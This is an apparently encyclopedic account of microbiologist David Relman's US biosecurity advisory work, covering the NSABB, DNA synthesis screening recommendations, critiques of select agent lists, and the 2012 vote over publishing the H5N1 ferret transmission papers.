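# David Relman's advisory roles in US biosecurity governance

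## The advisory bodies and the seats Relman held

David Relman is a microbiologist and infectious-disease physician at Stanford University, known for identifying previously unrecognized pathogens and for early surveys of the microbes in the human body. Since the mid-1990s he has advised the US government on biological threats through many boards, committees and panels.

Biosecurity, as the advisory bodies used the word, means keeping dangerous organisms, and the knowledge of how to make them or worsen them, away from people who would use them to do harm. The federal government has a direct interest in biosecurity because it funds a large share of American life science, and the same experiment can help one person design a vaccine and another design a weapon. Officials take outside advice on this through several kinds of body, and it is easy to misjudge Relman's part by confusing them. A recommendation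 represents the body that adopted it and may differ from what any one member thought. Relman spoke only for himself in his remarks and votes at meetings and in anything he published under his own name.

### How the government takes outside advice

The most public channel is the federal advisory committee, such as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Agencies appoint these committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which sets rules on public notice and open meetings. *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007), a briefing for Congress, describes how the NSABB worked. The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) appointed up to 25 voting members, who could not be federal employees, after consulting other agencies that do life-science research. Officials from about fifteen departments and agencies, including the intelligence community, sat alongside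 them without a vote. The full board met in public every quarter, but working groups drafted its texts in closed meetings and brought them to the board for approval.

Once the board approved a text, HHS would invite public comment and then decide whether to turn any of it into policy. When Shea was writing, in April 2007, the board had adopted several sets of recommendations but had not yet formally submitted them to the department. The Secretary could also ask for the board's view on a single paper, and apparently first did so in 2005, before *Science* published the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The members agreed unanimously that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse, and asked for an editorial on the security implications to run beside the article.

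The National Academies are a private scientific institution with a federal charter. They convene study committees to answer particular questions, and each committee gathers evidence and publishes a report with findings and recommendations. From 2004 to 2006, Relman co-chaired a committee on the biological weapons that new technology might make possible. According to its report, the members "agreed on five key findings and recommendations". The report is public, and agencies do not have to follow its recommendations.

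A forum at the Academies is a looser, standing group that holds workshops and publishes a summary of each, but makes no recommendations. A statement in a workshop summary is evidence that someone said it at the workshop, not that the Academies or the chair advised it.

Defense and intelligence agencies also assemble their own advisory panels. The agency picks the members, sets the question, receives the answer and decides how much of it others may read.

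The Defense Science Board, for decades the Pentagon's main scientific advisory group, was only partly open to the public. Like the NSABB, it was formally a federal advisory committee. The board's 2022 *DSB Charter* capped it at 40 members, whom the Pentagon's leadership approved for terms of one to four years, with annual renewal. Subcommittees could report only to the board, which had to deliberate on their advice at an announced, open meeting, and the public could request the records under the Freedom of Information Act. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Science Board*, a list of the board's reports, has only an executive summary for several of them, including the September 2020 biology study, the one closest to Relman's field.

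### From the anthrax letters to the NSABB

Before 2001 the health department could regulate the transfer of dangerous pathogens between laboratories, but not their possession. Congress passed two laws in response to the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed within weeks. Mark Hemphill, a policy chief at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, explained the laws to the NSABB in July 2006, according to the minutes in NIH's *Meeting Summary* (2006). The USA PATRIOT Act barred certain categories of people from any access to select agents, the listed pathogens and toxins that US rules control. A 2002 bioterrorism act extended the rules to possession. Laboratories now had to register, and anyone who needed access to the agents had to pass a Justice Department database check.

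These rules governed organisms and, in some cases, the genetic material to make them, but not information. A published method for making a virus deadlier is not a select agent, so people can read it without registering.

A National Academies study committee under Gerald Fink, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up that side of the problem between April 2002 and January 2003. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually called the Fink report. The committee wanted more oversight and more communication between scientists and government agencies, and it chose not to draw up a list of forbidden research. Shea lists seven recommendations. The committee proposed educating scientists about misuse and extending the existing review of recombinant DNA work to cover "experiments of concern". It left decisions about publication to scientists and journals,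 and relied on existing law to protect the materials themselves. It also asked for better contact between biologists and the security agencies, an international forum, and a national advisory board inside HHS. The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* describes a tiered scheme in which review would begin with research institutions' existing biosafety committees, with the new board above them.

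The White House welcomed the National Academy of Sciences report. The Arms Control Association's *National Academy of Sciences Releases Key Report on Biomedical Research* dates the report's release to October 8, 2003, and quotes President Bush's science adviser, John Marburger, who told a conference two weeks later that "no single action by the scientific community" could have done more to reassure the public.

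HHS chartered the board on March 4, 2004, using "Biosecurity" in its name instead of the Fink committee's proposed "Biodefense". The charter gave the board twelve responsibilities, nearly all of them to develop guidelines, advise or recommend, but no power to stop an experiment or a publication. Relman was a founding member of the board, which first met on June 30, 2005. He later chaired its working group on synthetic genomics, and in 2012 he took part in a disputed vote on whether journals should publish a bird flu study.

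### What counts as dual-use research of concern

One of the board's first jobs was to define which research should concern it. In the broad sense, dual-use research is any legitimate biological research that somebody could misuse to threaten public health or security, which includes much ordinary microbiology. The criteria the board adopted on July 13, 2006 define a narrower class, *dual-use research of concern*, with two tests. Someone must be able to misapply the results directly ("immediacy" in the minutes), and the consequences must be broad (scope). The assessor considers the current state of the science and what one could reasonably anticipate, so far-fetched misuse of much later research that builds on the work does not count.

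The board also singled out seven kinds of result that deserve careful thought. They are knowledge, products or technologies that:

1. make a biological agent or toxin more harmful;
2. defeat immunity or a vaccine, with no clinical or agricultural reason for doing so;
3. make an agent or toxin resist useful drugs or other countermeasures, or help it escape detection;
4. make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
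5. change which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. make a host population more susceptible;
7. create a new pathogen or toxin, or bring back one that has been eradicated or has died out.

The minutes describe the seven items on this list as examples that lie outside the criteria, though people often treat the list as the definition. An experiment can therefore fit one of the examples and still fall short of the threshold. Influenza researchers, for instance, routinely study transmissibility and host range.

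Dennis Kasper, who chaired the board, stressed that the label did not rule out doing the work or publishing it. He also thought that people skilled in biological research, such as the principal investigators, should make the assessment. Their expertise is a good reason to choose them, but doing so leaves the first judgment with the person who wants to run the experiment.

Members argued mostly about wording. Stanley Lemon asked whether "national security" would put off scientists abroad, and the board replaced the phrase in several places with language about society in general. The roll-call vote was then unanimous. The minutes list Relman among the voting members, so he helped adopt the definition, but they attribute no remarks on it to him.

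### The seats and their dates

Stanford University's *Curriculum Vitae* for Relman stops in 2016 and is the fullest list of his posts up to then. For the later years there are several official biographies, which mostly agree with it and with each other. His main seats were these:

| Years | Body | Role | Kind of body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | Biological Warfare Defense Review Panel, Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | Member | Defense panel |
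| 2001 | Chemical and biological technology review, Office of the Secretary of Defense | Consultant | Defense review |
| 2004–06 | Committee on technology and next-generation biowarfare threats, National Academies | Co-chair | Study committee |
| 2005–06 | Senior Advisory Group for Biodefense, Office of the Secretary of Defense | Member | Defense panel |
| 2005–14 | NSABB | Founding member | Federal advisory committee |
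| 2005–17 | Forum on Microbial Threats, National Academies | Member; chair from 2007 | Forum |
| 2009–11 | Review of the science in the FBI anthrax investigation, National Academies | Vice-chair | Study committee |
| From 2011 | Synthetic Biology Panel, DARPA | Member | Defense panel |
| 2016 | Working Group on Biodefense, President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Member | White House working group |
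| 2016 to 2024 or 2025 | Intelligence Community Studies Board, National Academies | Member | Standing board |
| 2019–20 | Committee on unexplained illnesses at overseas embassies, National Academies | Chair | Study committee |
| In 2023; full dates not public | Science and technology advisory committee, National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center | Member | Homeland Security laboratory committee |
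| By 2023 to 2025 or so | Defense Science Board | Member | Federal advisory committee |
| May 2024 – January 2025 | Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, White House | Senior adviser | Government office |

The Intelligence Community Studies Board is a National Academies board that studies the intelligence agencies. The International Society for Infectious Diseases' *David Relman*, which dates from 2021 or later, lists him as a current member. So does the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *David Relman*, which is recent enough to mention his 2024 White House post. By November 2025, the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Award Winners* (2025) listed the seat as past service. He therefore probably left in 2024 or 2025, although such biographies can lag well behind events.

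### The Forum on Microbial Threats

Relman joined the Forum in 2005 and chaired it from 2007 to 2017. Stanford University's *David Relman* confirms the dates of his chairmanship. His seat on the Forum was his longest advisory commitment and had the least formal power of any he held. The Forum brought together people who work on infectious disease and published what they said. The Institute of Medicine's *Ending the War Metaphor* (2006) is typical of its publications. It summarizes a workshop on how microbes and their hosts live together and includes biographies of the members.

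Of the workshops held under Relman, a 2011 workshop on synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, came closest to the dual-use debate. The Institute of Medicine, then the Academies' health arm, published the summary as *The Science and Applications of Synthetic and Systems Biology*. A chair can help choose the Forum's subjects and speakers but cannot make it recommend anything, so Relman's ten years as chair are better evidence of his standing among infectious-disease scientists than of any effect on policy.

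### Two National Academies reviews

From 2009 to 2011, Relman was vice-chair of the committee that reviewed the FBI's science in the anthrax case. The committee examined the scientific methods that investigators had used on the mailed spores, but its remit did not include determining who sent the letters. It reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

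The second review concerned Havana syndrome, the press's name for a set of neurological symptoms that US personnel at the embassy in Havana began to report in 2016. Staff in China later reported illnesses too. Relman chaired the committee that advised the State Department on these cases in 2019 and 2020. The committee judged directed, pulsed radio-frequency energy the most plausible of the mechanisms it considered, but it also wrote that "each possible cause remains speculative" and that nobody should take the report as conclusive. Headlines at the time mentioned the radio-frequency finding but tended to leave out these caveats.

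### The defense, intelligence and White House posts

Relman then co-chaired a panel on the same illnesses, known as Havana syndrome, for the US intelligence community, according to the Stanford Department of Medicine's *Preparing for the Next Pandemic*. The article doesn't give the panel's dates or conclusions, and the National Academies report is not a substitute for them.

Less is public about the other closed panels. For the DARPA panels and the Pentagon's biodefense group of 2005 and 2006, the record is a title and some years on a CV. There is even less about the Homeland Security seat. The Defense Science Board's *David Relman*, a biography from 2023, mentions in passing that he sat on the advisory committee of the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, the department's biodefense laboratory. What he argued on any of these panels is not public, and neither is what the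 agencies did with the advice. His appointments do show that defense officials kept asking him back over more than two decades.

Relman joined the Defense Science Board sometime between his 2016 CV, which does not mention it, and his 2023 biography, which lists him as a full member. The end of his service is easier to date. On April 23, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025), that ended the service of everyone on the advisory committees then under review and gave sponsors two days to tell them. Maher (2025), in *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members*, reported that the order covered any group whose members neither the president nor Congress appoints, and the Defense Science Board was one of those.

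The memorandum does not quite prove that Relman left that week, because it named no one and let the Deputy Secretary keep individual members for national security reasons, but later sources also indicate that he left. The University of Arizona's *David Relman, MD*, written in 2025 or later, describes his membership in the past tense. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had merged the board with the Defense Innovation Board to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. In May 2026 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, published a list of the new board's members that does not include Relman. His seat most likely ended in April 2025, and at the latest with the merger.

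Unlike his other roles, Relman's White House job was inside the government. Congress had created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to advise the president and coordinate the agencies that deal with biological threats. Its director, Major General Paul Friedrichs, invited Relman to join, according to *David Relman appointed to serve for the Office of Pandemic Preparedness*, an announcement from CISAC, his security center at Stanford. His topics were to include avian influenza, gaps in preparedness policy between agencies, and the security of genomic data where biology meets artificial intelligence. The announcement mentions no role for him in the policy on dual-use and pandemic-pathogen research that the White House issued that May.

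The Stanford Department of Medicine says Relman began a six-month sabbatical in late April 2024, while the University of Arizona and the American Academy of Sciences and Letters both give his dates as May 2024 to January 2025. He may have stayed longer than planned. H5N1 bird flu was spreading through American dairy herds when he arrived, and the department describes much of his work as meetings to stop the agencies from contradicting each other. He was there to provide a working scientist's view of infectious disease, and he was most interested in anticipating problems, including those that well-intentioned science might create.

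The office emptied soon after he left. It had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 and had been empty since mid-2025 when the administration brought in one health official and a second person for biosecurity in 2026, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*.

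## Advice on DNA synthesis and synthetic biology, 2004 to 2010

From 2004 to 2006, Relman co-chaired a National Academies committee with Stanley Lemon, a virologist who also served with him on the NSABB. The committee had to judge how new technology might change biological weapons over the next five to ten years. It refused to list future threats, though many readers would have liked it to. It expected any list to go out of date within months, partly because important techniques had come to prominence during its work.

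The committee published its conclusions as the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), usually called the Lemon–Relman report. It made five recommendations:

1. Keep information in the life sciences as open as possible, and restrict the results of fundamental research only by formal classification.
2. Take a broader view of biological threats than the select agent list allows.
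3. Give the security agencies better scientific expertise, including an independent advisory group for the intelligence community, created by law.
4. Build a shared sense of responsibility among life scientists worldwide, with codes of conduct.
5. Strengthen public health, from early detection of outbreaks to drugs and vaccines that work against many threats.

The argument for openness is based on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Early in the Cold War, the United States had a near monopoly on nuclear knowledge, and nuclear scientists were used to secrecy. Biological knowledge was already spread across many countries and disciplines, so American controls would miss most of it and would slow work on vaccines and treatments. When SARS appeared in 2003, scientists isolated the virus and posted its full sequence within six weeks, and laboratories around the world began work on diagnostic tests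 at once.

The committee accepted that the government might in rare cases need to withhold information, such as explicit instructions for making and delivering a weapon. But it admitted that it had "labored without much success to define such circumstances". It noted that the job of writing guidelines belonged to the new NSABB, of which Relman was already a member.

### The case against fixed lists

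Lemon told the NSABB in July 2006 that weapons programs from the 1960s to the 1980s largely determined which organisms were on the select agent list. His and Relman's committee doubted that any authority could write a complete list and keep it complete, and worried that its omissions would give people a false sense of security. The committee wanted officials to consider the properties that make a pathogen or toxin dangerous, and how technology might change those properties.

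The committee objected to treating one list of names as a description of the threat, but it did not want to abolish lists. Agencies with limited money have to set priorities, and the committee thought they might need several lists for different purposes.

Oversight based on properties works only if someone can recognize those properties. In 2006, nobody could reliably do that for a newly designed piece of DNA, and Relman faced this problem in his next assignment.

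### Synthetic DNA and the select agent rules

The NSABB launched its Working Group on Synthetic Genomics on November 22, 2005, with Relman as chair. The group was to decide whether the select agent rules still worked now that laboratories could make genetic material from scratch, and then to look for dual-use problems in the wider field of synthetic biology. Its eight voting members were six scientists, a retired judge and a retired Air Force general. Officials from defense, health, intelligence and other agencies joined them. The group consulted gene-synthesis companies, virologists, regulators and others.

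The select agent rules worked best when a laboratory could get a virus only from nature or another laboratory. By 2006, companies were selling DNA made to order, and scientists could recover some listed viruses from DNA alone. In his March 2006 progress report to the board, *Working Group on Synthetic Genomics*, Relman noted that this still took real skill. The rules applied to genetic material that could itself produce a listed virus, including synthetic material, but did not explicitly require companies to check what their customers ordered.

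DNA synthesis companies had decided for themselves whether and how to screen orders. Relman showed the board a 2005 *New Scientist* survey of twelve suppliers on whether they checked orders for dangerous sequences. Five said yes and one said usually, while three did not do it routinely and three did not do it at all. Those that screened had no agreed method. John Mulligan, who ran the gene-synthesis company Blue Heron Biotechnology, told the board in July 2006 that his firm read the select agent rules somewhat more broadly than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did, according to NIH's minutes.

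Better guidance could fix some of these problems, but the scientific ones were harder. An ordered sequence that exactly matches a listed pathogen is easy to classify. Relman told the board that anything less than a full match was uncertain, and that scientists had not agreed on where to set the cutoff. Researchers had already combined material from different listed viruses into new ones that fitted no existing category, and no one could reliably predict from a sequence how harmful an organism would be.

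Congress had nonetheless set a threshold for smallpox. A federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly produce, synthesize or engineer the variola virus, which causes the disease, and defines the virus to include any derivative with more than 85% of its gene sequence. The figure is arbitrary, because two viruses can share most of their sequence and still differ greatly in the harm they do.

In July the working group proposed only that lawmakers re-examine the wording. Susan Ehrlich, the retired judge, thought the board should call for repeal. Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, also found the statute confusing, but he wanted tighter control and said that variola DNA should exist nowhere in the country except at the CDC. Relman agreed that variola was a special case, but he pointed out that World Health Organization guidelines let other laboratories hold less than 20%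 of the genome, and that the international resolution's legal standing in the United States was in question.

The full board took up the group's report on October 25, 2006, and NSABB (2006) recorded unanimous support with minor edits. The final version is dated December. Relman's slides for that meeting, *NSABB Working Group on Synthetic Genomics Recommendations to the Board* (2006), set out four groups of recommendations to the government:

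1. **Guidance.** Clarify which genetic material the select agent rules cover, and make sure that researchers and suppliers know their duties.
2. **Screening.** Develop standards for checking orders, interpreting the results and keeping records. Require federal grantees and contractors to buy from suppliers that screen. Discuss common standards with other countries.
3. **Law and regulation.** Repeal the smallpox provision, check that biosafety guidelines cover synthetic DNA, and reconcile the select agent rules with the export control list.
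4. **Classification.** Ask experts whether a system based on predicted properties could replace the list of named agents, and work with other countries on any change.

The advice had become firmer since the July draft. It now included Ehrlich's repeal and the purchasing requirement. The draft had no such requirement and had recommended only that the government promote good practice in ordering and screening.

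### Cost, efficiency and foreign suppliers

Mulligan presented the industry's view to the board in July. Gene synthesis was then a business of about $30 million a year, split among 30 to 50 mostly small companies, with prices falling by 30% to 50% a year. Even simple screening required someone with a doctorate to look at each match, and most matches were false alarms. Some firms also worried that a company that screened badly might face more liability than one that did not screen at all.

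Rules that delayed orders would also reduce what researchers could save by buying DNA ready-made. Mulligan estimated that they spent $300 million to $500 million a year on reagents for copying and modifying genes, and ready-made DNA could replace much of that work at lower cost. Casadevall doubted that companies could judge malicious intent from an order, because how harmful a microbe is depends partly on the person it infects.

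Mark Nance, a board member and a lawyer in the medical diagnostics industry, asked how an American company that screened could compete with foreign ones that did not. Mulligan said his firm was already doing so. He and others had set up an industry consortium that June to improve screening software together and lower its cost. He also favored a central government record of customers who ordered a broad range of restricted sequences.

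The board's purchasing requirement partly addresses the concern about foreign competition because it applies to the buyer. A university with a federal grant would have to use a supplier that screened, whether that supplier was in the United States or abroad. The requirement would not cover privately funded buyers, and it could not make foreign governments adopt the same rule.

### Relman's own view of threat lists

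Relman and his fellow board member Arturo Casadevall, then at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, made a stronger argument in February 2010. *Microbial threat lists* (Casadevall and Relman, 2010) criticized the select agent list itself, which by then had about 80 entries, and argued that such lists might make society *more* vulnerable to both natural epidemics and attacks.

They reasoned that some capable scientists will avoid working on listed organisms, because the required background checks can be intrusive and slow, violations can bring heavy penalties, and such scientists can usually choose another subject. An organism may be listed partly because there is no vaccine for it, and the listing then slows the research that might produce one. Officials had effectively conceded this point when they removed soybean rust, a crop disease, from the list, partly because research on managing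 it was urgent.

Unregistered laboratories also had to destroy or transfer any listed organism they isolated. Casadevall and Relman had heard that many collections were destroyed when the rules took effect, though they called this evidence anecdotal. Investigators of a future attack would need such collections to trace a strain. Relman was then studying a similar problem in the anthrax review.

Casadevall and Relman searched the biomedical literature to gauge whether the rules were holding research back. They found 1,049 papers on anthrax toxin and 171 on the bacterium's capsule, although both matter to the disease. They attributed the gap to the rules, because scientists could study the toxin in an unlisted strain, while every strain with a capsule was on the list. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because anthrax toxin also interests cancer researchers, as they noted in the article,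 and they made no comparison with the years before the rules.

Their better argument is that a pathogen's danger depends partly on the host's immunity, so it can change even if the pathogen does not, and a list of microbes leaves this out. Smallpox was a less attractive weapon when nearly everyone was vaccinated, and polio could become a more attractive one if vaccination stops after eradication. They questioned the listing of the 1918 influenza virus on the same grounds, since related strains had circulated among people for most of a century. They credited the list with giving prosecutors a useful tool and with restricting access to agents that are hard to find in nature, especially smallpox.

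At the government's request, the National Research Council studied whether oversight could rest on features predicted from genetic sequence instead of a list of agents. Eddy, in *Sequence based classification of Select Agents*, listed Relman and Casadevall among the people who took part in the discussions. The council concluded in 2010 that prediction was not good enough to replace the list and would not be for the foreseeable future. According to *Trimming tiers* (2025), the list had grown from 46 entries in 1996 to 79 by 2008, and after a 2010 executive order the agencies kept it but cut it to 66 and put the most dangerous agents in a top tier. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* (2018) extends the Casadevall–Relman objection to the later federal policy on dual-use research, which also applied to a specific list of agents.

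### Synthetic biology outside the university

The working group's second task took longer. In October 2007 it held a roundtable with the committee that advises NIH on recombinant DNA, and asked scientists how well they could predict the behavior of an organism they had designed. The scientists said they could not predict it well. This was partly reassuring, because it meant custom-made pathogens were still very hard to produce, but it also meant nobody could properly assess the risk of an organism unlike anything in nature.

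In February 2008 Relman presented preliminary findings to NSABB. In his slides, *Assessing Biosecurity Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology*, he reported "no current need for special biosecurity oversight" of the field, because the general framework for dual-use research that the board had proposed in 2007 should be enough. In *Addressing Biosecurity Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology*, published in April 2010, the board repeated that its framework should be adequate, but it pointed out that there was still no federal policy and "strongly" urged the government to adopt one.

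The board's first recommendation was to put synthetic biology under institutional review. The board also asked the government to extend oversight of dual-use research beyond universities and the life sciences, educate the people most likely to do this work, and watch for advances that would change the risks.

The board worried most about who was doing synthetic biology. The field had attracted engineers, chemists and computer modelers, some of whom did not think of their work as biology and had never been trained in its risks. Companies, high school students and amateurs were also taking it up. Existing oversight was designed for life scientists at institutions with biosafety committees, so it could miss many of these people.

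The board thought the variety of newcomers was good for science, and that holding students to the same rules as industry would be unrealistic and might discourage them. It noted that some amateurs were already discussing safety and writing codes of ethics. But it worried that people new to the subject might think handling microbes safely was their only responsibility, and never consider how someone could misuse their results.

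The board wanted oversight to be "uniform and comprehensive", but its framework depended on researchers reporting to an institution. For people outside institutions, it proposed education, but conceded that they would be hard to reach.

Soon after the report came out, the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome. In October 2010, Relman asked whether the board's advice still applied. In his slides, *Consideration of Advances in Synthetic Biology in Relation to the NSABB Report* (2010), he raised the possibility that the cell was only an incremental advance, since the institute had put a copy of a natural genome into an existing cell. He thought the ability to build DNA had far outpaced the ability to design it. For now, the risks came from remaking and modifying known organisms, and risks from new designs would come later. If so, checking DNA orders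 against known pathogens addressed the more immediate risk.

### What became of the screening advice

The Department of Health and Human Services published draft screening guidance in late 2009, and Relman included it as a "recent development" in *Addressing Biosecurity Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology*, his slides on the draft report. In the final version, published in October 2010, the department asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to check both the customer and the sequence, and to keep records. Compliance was voluntary. The sequences of concern came mainly from the select agent list, which Relman had criticized in February 2010.

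Only some of the other changes advised in 2006 took place. NIH extended its biosafety guidelines to synthetic DNA in 2013, but Congress did not repeal the smallpox provision.

HHS revised its guidance in October 2023. The new version, also voluntary, covered RNA and shorter pieces of DNA. It included advice for customers and for manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

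The purchasing requirement took almost eighteen years to reach federal policy. In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework that would require recipients of federal research money to buy from suppliers that screened orders, starting in spring 2025. From October 2026, suppliers were also to look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from a listed organism. This was closer to what the Lemon–Relman committee had wanted.

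In an executive order of May 5, 2025, President Trump directed the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and make its terms enforceable. The deadline passed that August without a new version, which left federally funded buyers without a settled rule. Federal law still did not require DNA companies in general to screen their orders.

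## The bird flu papers and the vote against publication, 2011 to 2014

In October 2011 the NSABB had to advise on two papers that seemed to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, a risk that screening DNA orders does not address. Relman first agreed with the rest of the board, but four months later he voted against the majority.

### What the ferret experiments showed

H5N1 bird flu began devastating bird populations in 1997. It rarely infected people, but more than half of the known patients died. The virus did not spread easily between people, and health officials wanted to know whether that could change. An expert panel that NIH convened in 2006 made the question a research priority. NIH then funded projects by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. One panel member recalled that the group looked closely at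 laboratory safety but that misuse "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a 2012 article reprinted from *Nature*.

Both teams worked with ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in studies of how flu spreads. Fouchier's team produced a form of H5N1 that spread through the air from ferret to ferret. Kawaoka's team got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder flu virus. Nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, so the results were a useful warning, but they might also help someone make such a virus on purpose. Fouchier described his work in ominous terms at a conference in Malta in September 2011. By then he was seeking to publish in *Science* and Kawaoka in *Nature*, and the US government passed both manuscripts to the board.

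No one had formally reviewed the projects for misuse before they began, because no federal policy required it. The framework the board proposed in 2007 relied on researchers to watch for risks in their own and their colleagues' projects, possibly with help from their institutions' biosafety committees. The board had also advised the government to plan for communicating sensitive results, including by restricted publication. Scientists resisted new procedures, and the government did not act on most of this advice. Yet the experiments fitted at least two of the seven kinds of result that the board had singled out for careful thought.

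The main precedent was the board's support in 2005 for publishing the 1918 influenza work. Paul Keim, a microbiologist and the board's acting chair during the H5N1 dispute, told *Nature* that he now wished the members had taken longer over that decision, since it raised many of the same issues. An important difference is that many people had already been exposed to relatives of the 1918 virus, while most had no exposure to anything like H5N1.

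### The advice to redact

Starting October 12, eight board members received the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the board soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks, the members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

On November 21, 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. It had never before advised restricting a paper. The decision was unanimous, as Relman later wrote in *The Increasingly Compelling Moral Responsibilities of Life Scientists* (2013), so he shared the board's view at this stage. Casadevall at first disliked the idea and feared it would lead to further restrictions. He changed his mind when he saw how easily others might repeat the work.

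The health department announced in late December that it would follow the advice. NIH's leaders defended the research itself in a newspaper article, *A flu virus risk worth taking*, arguing that knowing the relevant changes could help health officials recognize a dangerous virus in nature. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

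### How redaction fell away

In mid-February the World Health Organization held a closed meeting in Geneva, attended mostly by academic flu researchers. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented new data and explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which many people had not understood. The participants recommended publishing both papers in full. MDedge's *Controversy Over H5N1 Flu Continues* reported that Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the work, then called on the board to reconsider.

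By the time the board met again, redaction also looked impossible. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that US policy since 1985 had recognized the results of fundamental research only as open or classified. The government could hardly classify work that scientists had done in ordinary laboratories and already discussed abroad. Export-control law might have restricted it, but NIH director Francis Collins told the board that export rules, together with other countries' freedom-of-information laws, ruled out any quick system for selective release.

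Redaction also posed a diplomatic difficulty. In 2011, after years of negotiation, countries had agreed to share flu samples and information through the WHO. Indonesia and other countries with H5N1 outbreaks could take redaction to mean that Americans were withholding findings those countries needed. The members therefore had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

### The votes of March 29–30, 2012

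The board met in closed session at NIH. Members read the revised manuscripts for two hours, heard from both authors, and reportedly questioned Fouchier for another two hours. All 18 members who voted recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

Relman voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. He told *Nature* that he had seen "no new data that for me diminished the evidence for mammal-to-mammal transmissibility". He was also not convinced that the altered viruses were less virulent than the H5N1 they came from.

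NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority judged that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the paper would not enable misuse in the near term. The minority concluded from the same manuscript that the viruses appeared to be both. The minority was less concerned about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains.

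Much of this disagreement was about the burden of proof. Relman wanted evidence that the new virus was milder before treating it as such, whereas the majority was satisfied because the manuscript did not appear to show that it was as deadly. Keim said that even the twelve who voted to publish were uneasy about the uncertainty. That supports Relman's view that the new information had not settled the matter, but it does not show that the virus was as dangerous as he feared. The majority also made it a condition that the paper leave out any further information that would let someone build a virus with both properties.

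The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance of flu in animals and people, and might help with decisions about vaccines. The minority replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, that focusing on the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones, and that existing surveillance could not catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Brendan Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* cites an analysis by *Nature* that backs part of the minority's case, suggesting that surveillance programs needed other kinds of support before they could use such data.

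Collins announced on April 19 that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. In his *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), he repeated the majority's arguments about surveillance and misuse but did not discuss why six members had disagreed. Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June.

### The virologists' case

Fouchier and two colleagues had argued in a March article that the alarm was excessive, according to CIDRAP News' *Scientists volley ahead of more dual-use H5N1 debate* (2012). They wrote that the techniques were already well known and that terrorists had cheaper and easier options, so censorship would create only "a false sense of security". They also thought the reported death rate of almost 60% might be a vast overestimate.

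The point about terrorists is reasonable, but it does not cover a careless laboratory that repeats the work without proper precautions. Nicole Bouvier, a flu researcher at Mount Sinai, also opposed redaction, but she wrote that the true death rate would have to be orders of magnitude lower to provide much comfort if someone released such a virus. She argued that redaction would set a bad precedent for little gain in security, since the methods and data had already circulated.

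### The complaint about the meeting

Relman also objected to how NIH had run the reassessment. He thought the process was unbalanced, and he had too little time to assess new data that had not yet gone through peer review.

Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher at the University of Minnesota and another of the six, complained in more detail. His six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official who directed the board, leaked in April, and CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes it. Osterholm believed that officials had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred", although he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. The experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work were doing similar research themselves. Nobody from front-line H5N1 surveillance spoke, and he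 called the classified security briefing useless. He also reported that Fouchier had mentioned a further finding, not in the manuscript, that would soon revive the dispute. Susan Ehrlich, the retired judge, who had also voted no, said the letter made "very valid points".

Patterson disagreed with the complaints. The board's findings mention public health officials, security experts and foreign participants, so the board did not hear only from the researchers. That does not address Osterholm's main complaint, that the technical experts had an interest in the result.

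NIH had funded the experiments and also managed the board, and many board members relied on NIH grants. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending a funder, but said he followed his conscience and favored publishing both papers. Fauci called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". There is no evidence that such pressure changed a vote.

Redaction was no longer an option, and that probably mattered more. Keim and several other members still preferred controlled access after the meeting, but members had only two options left to choose between. The 12 to 6 vote therefore probably overstates how many of them thought full publication was best.

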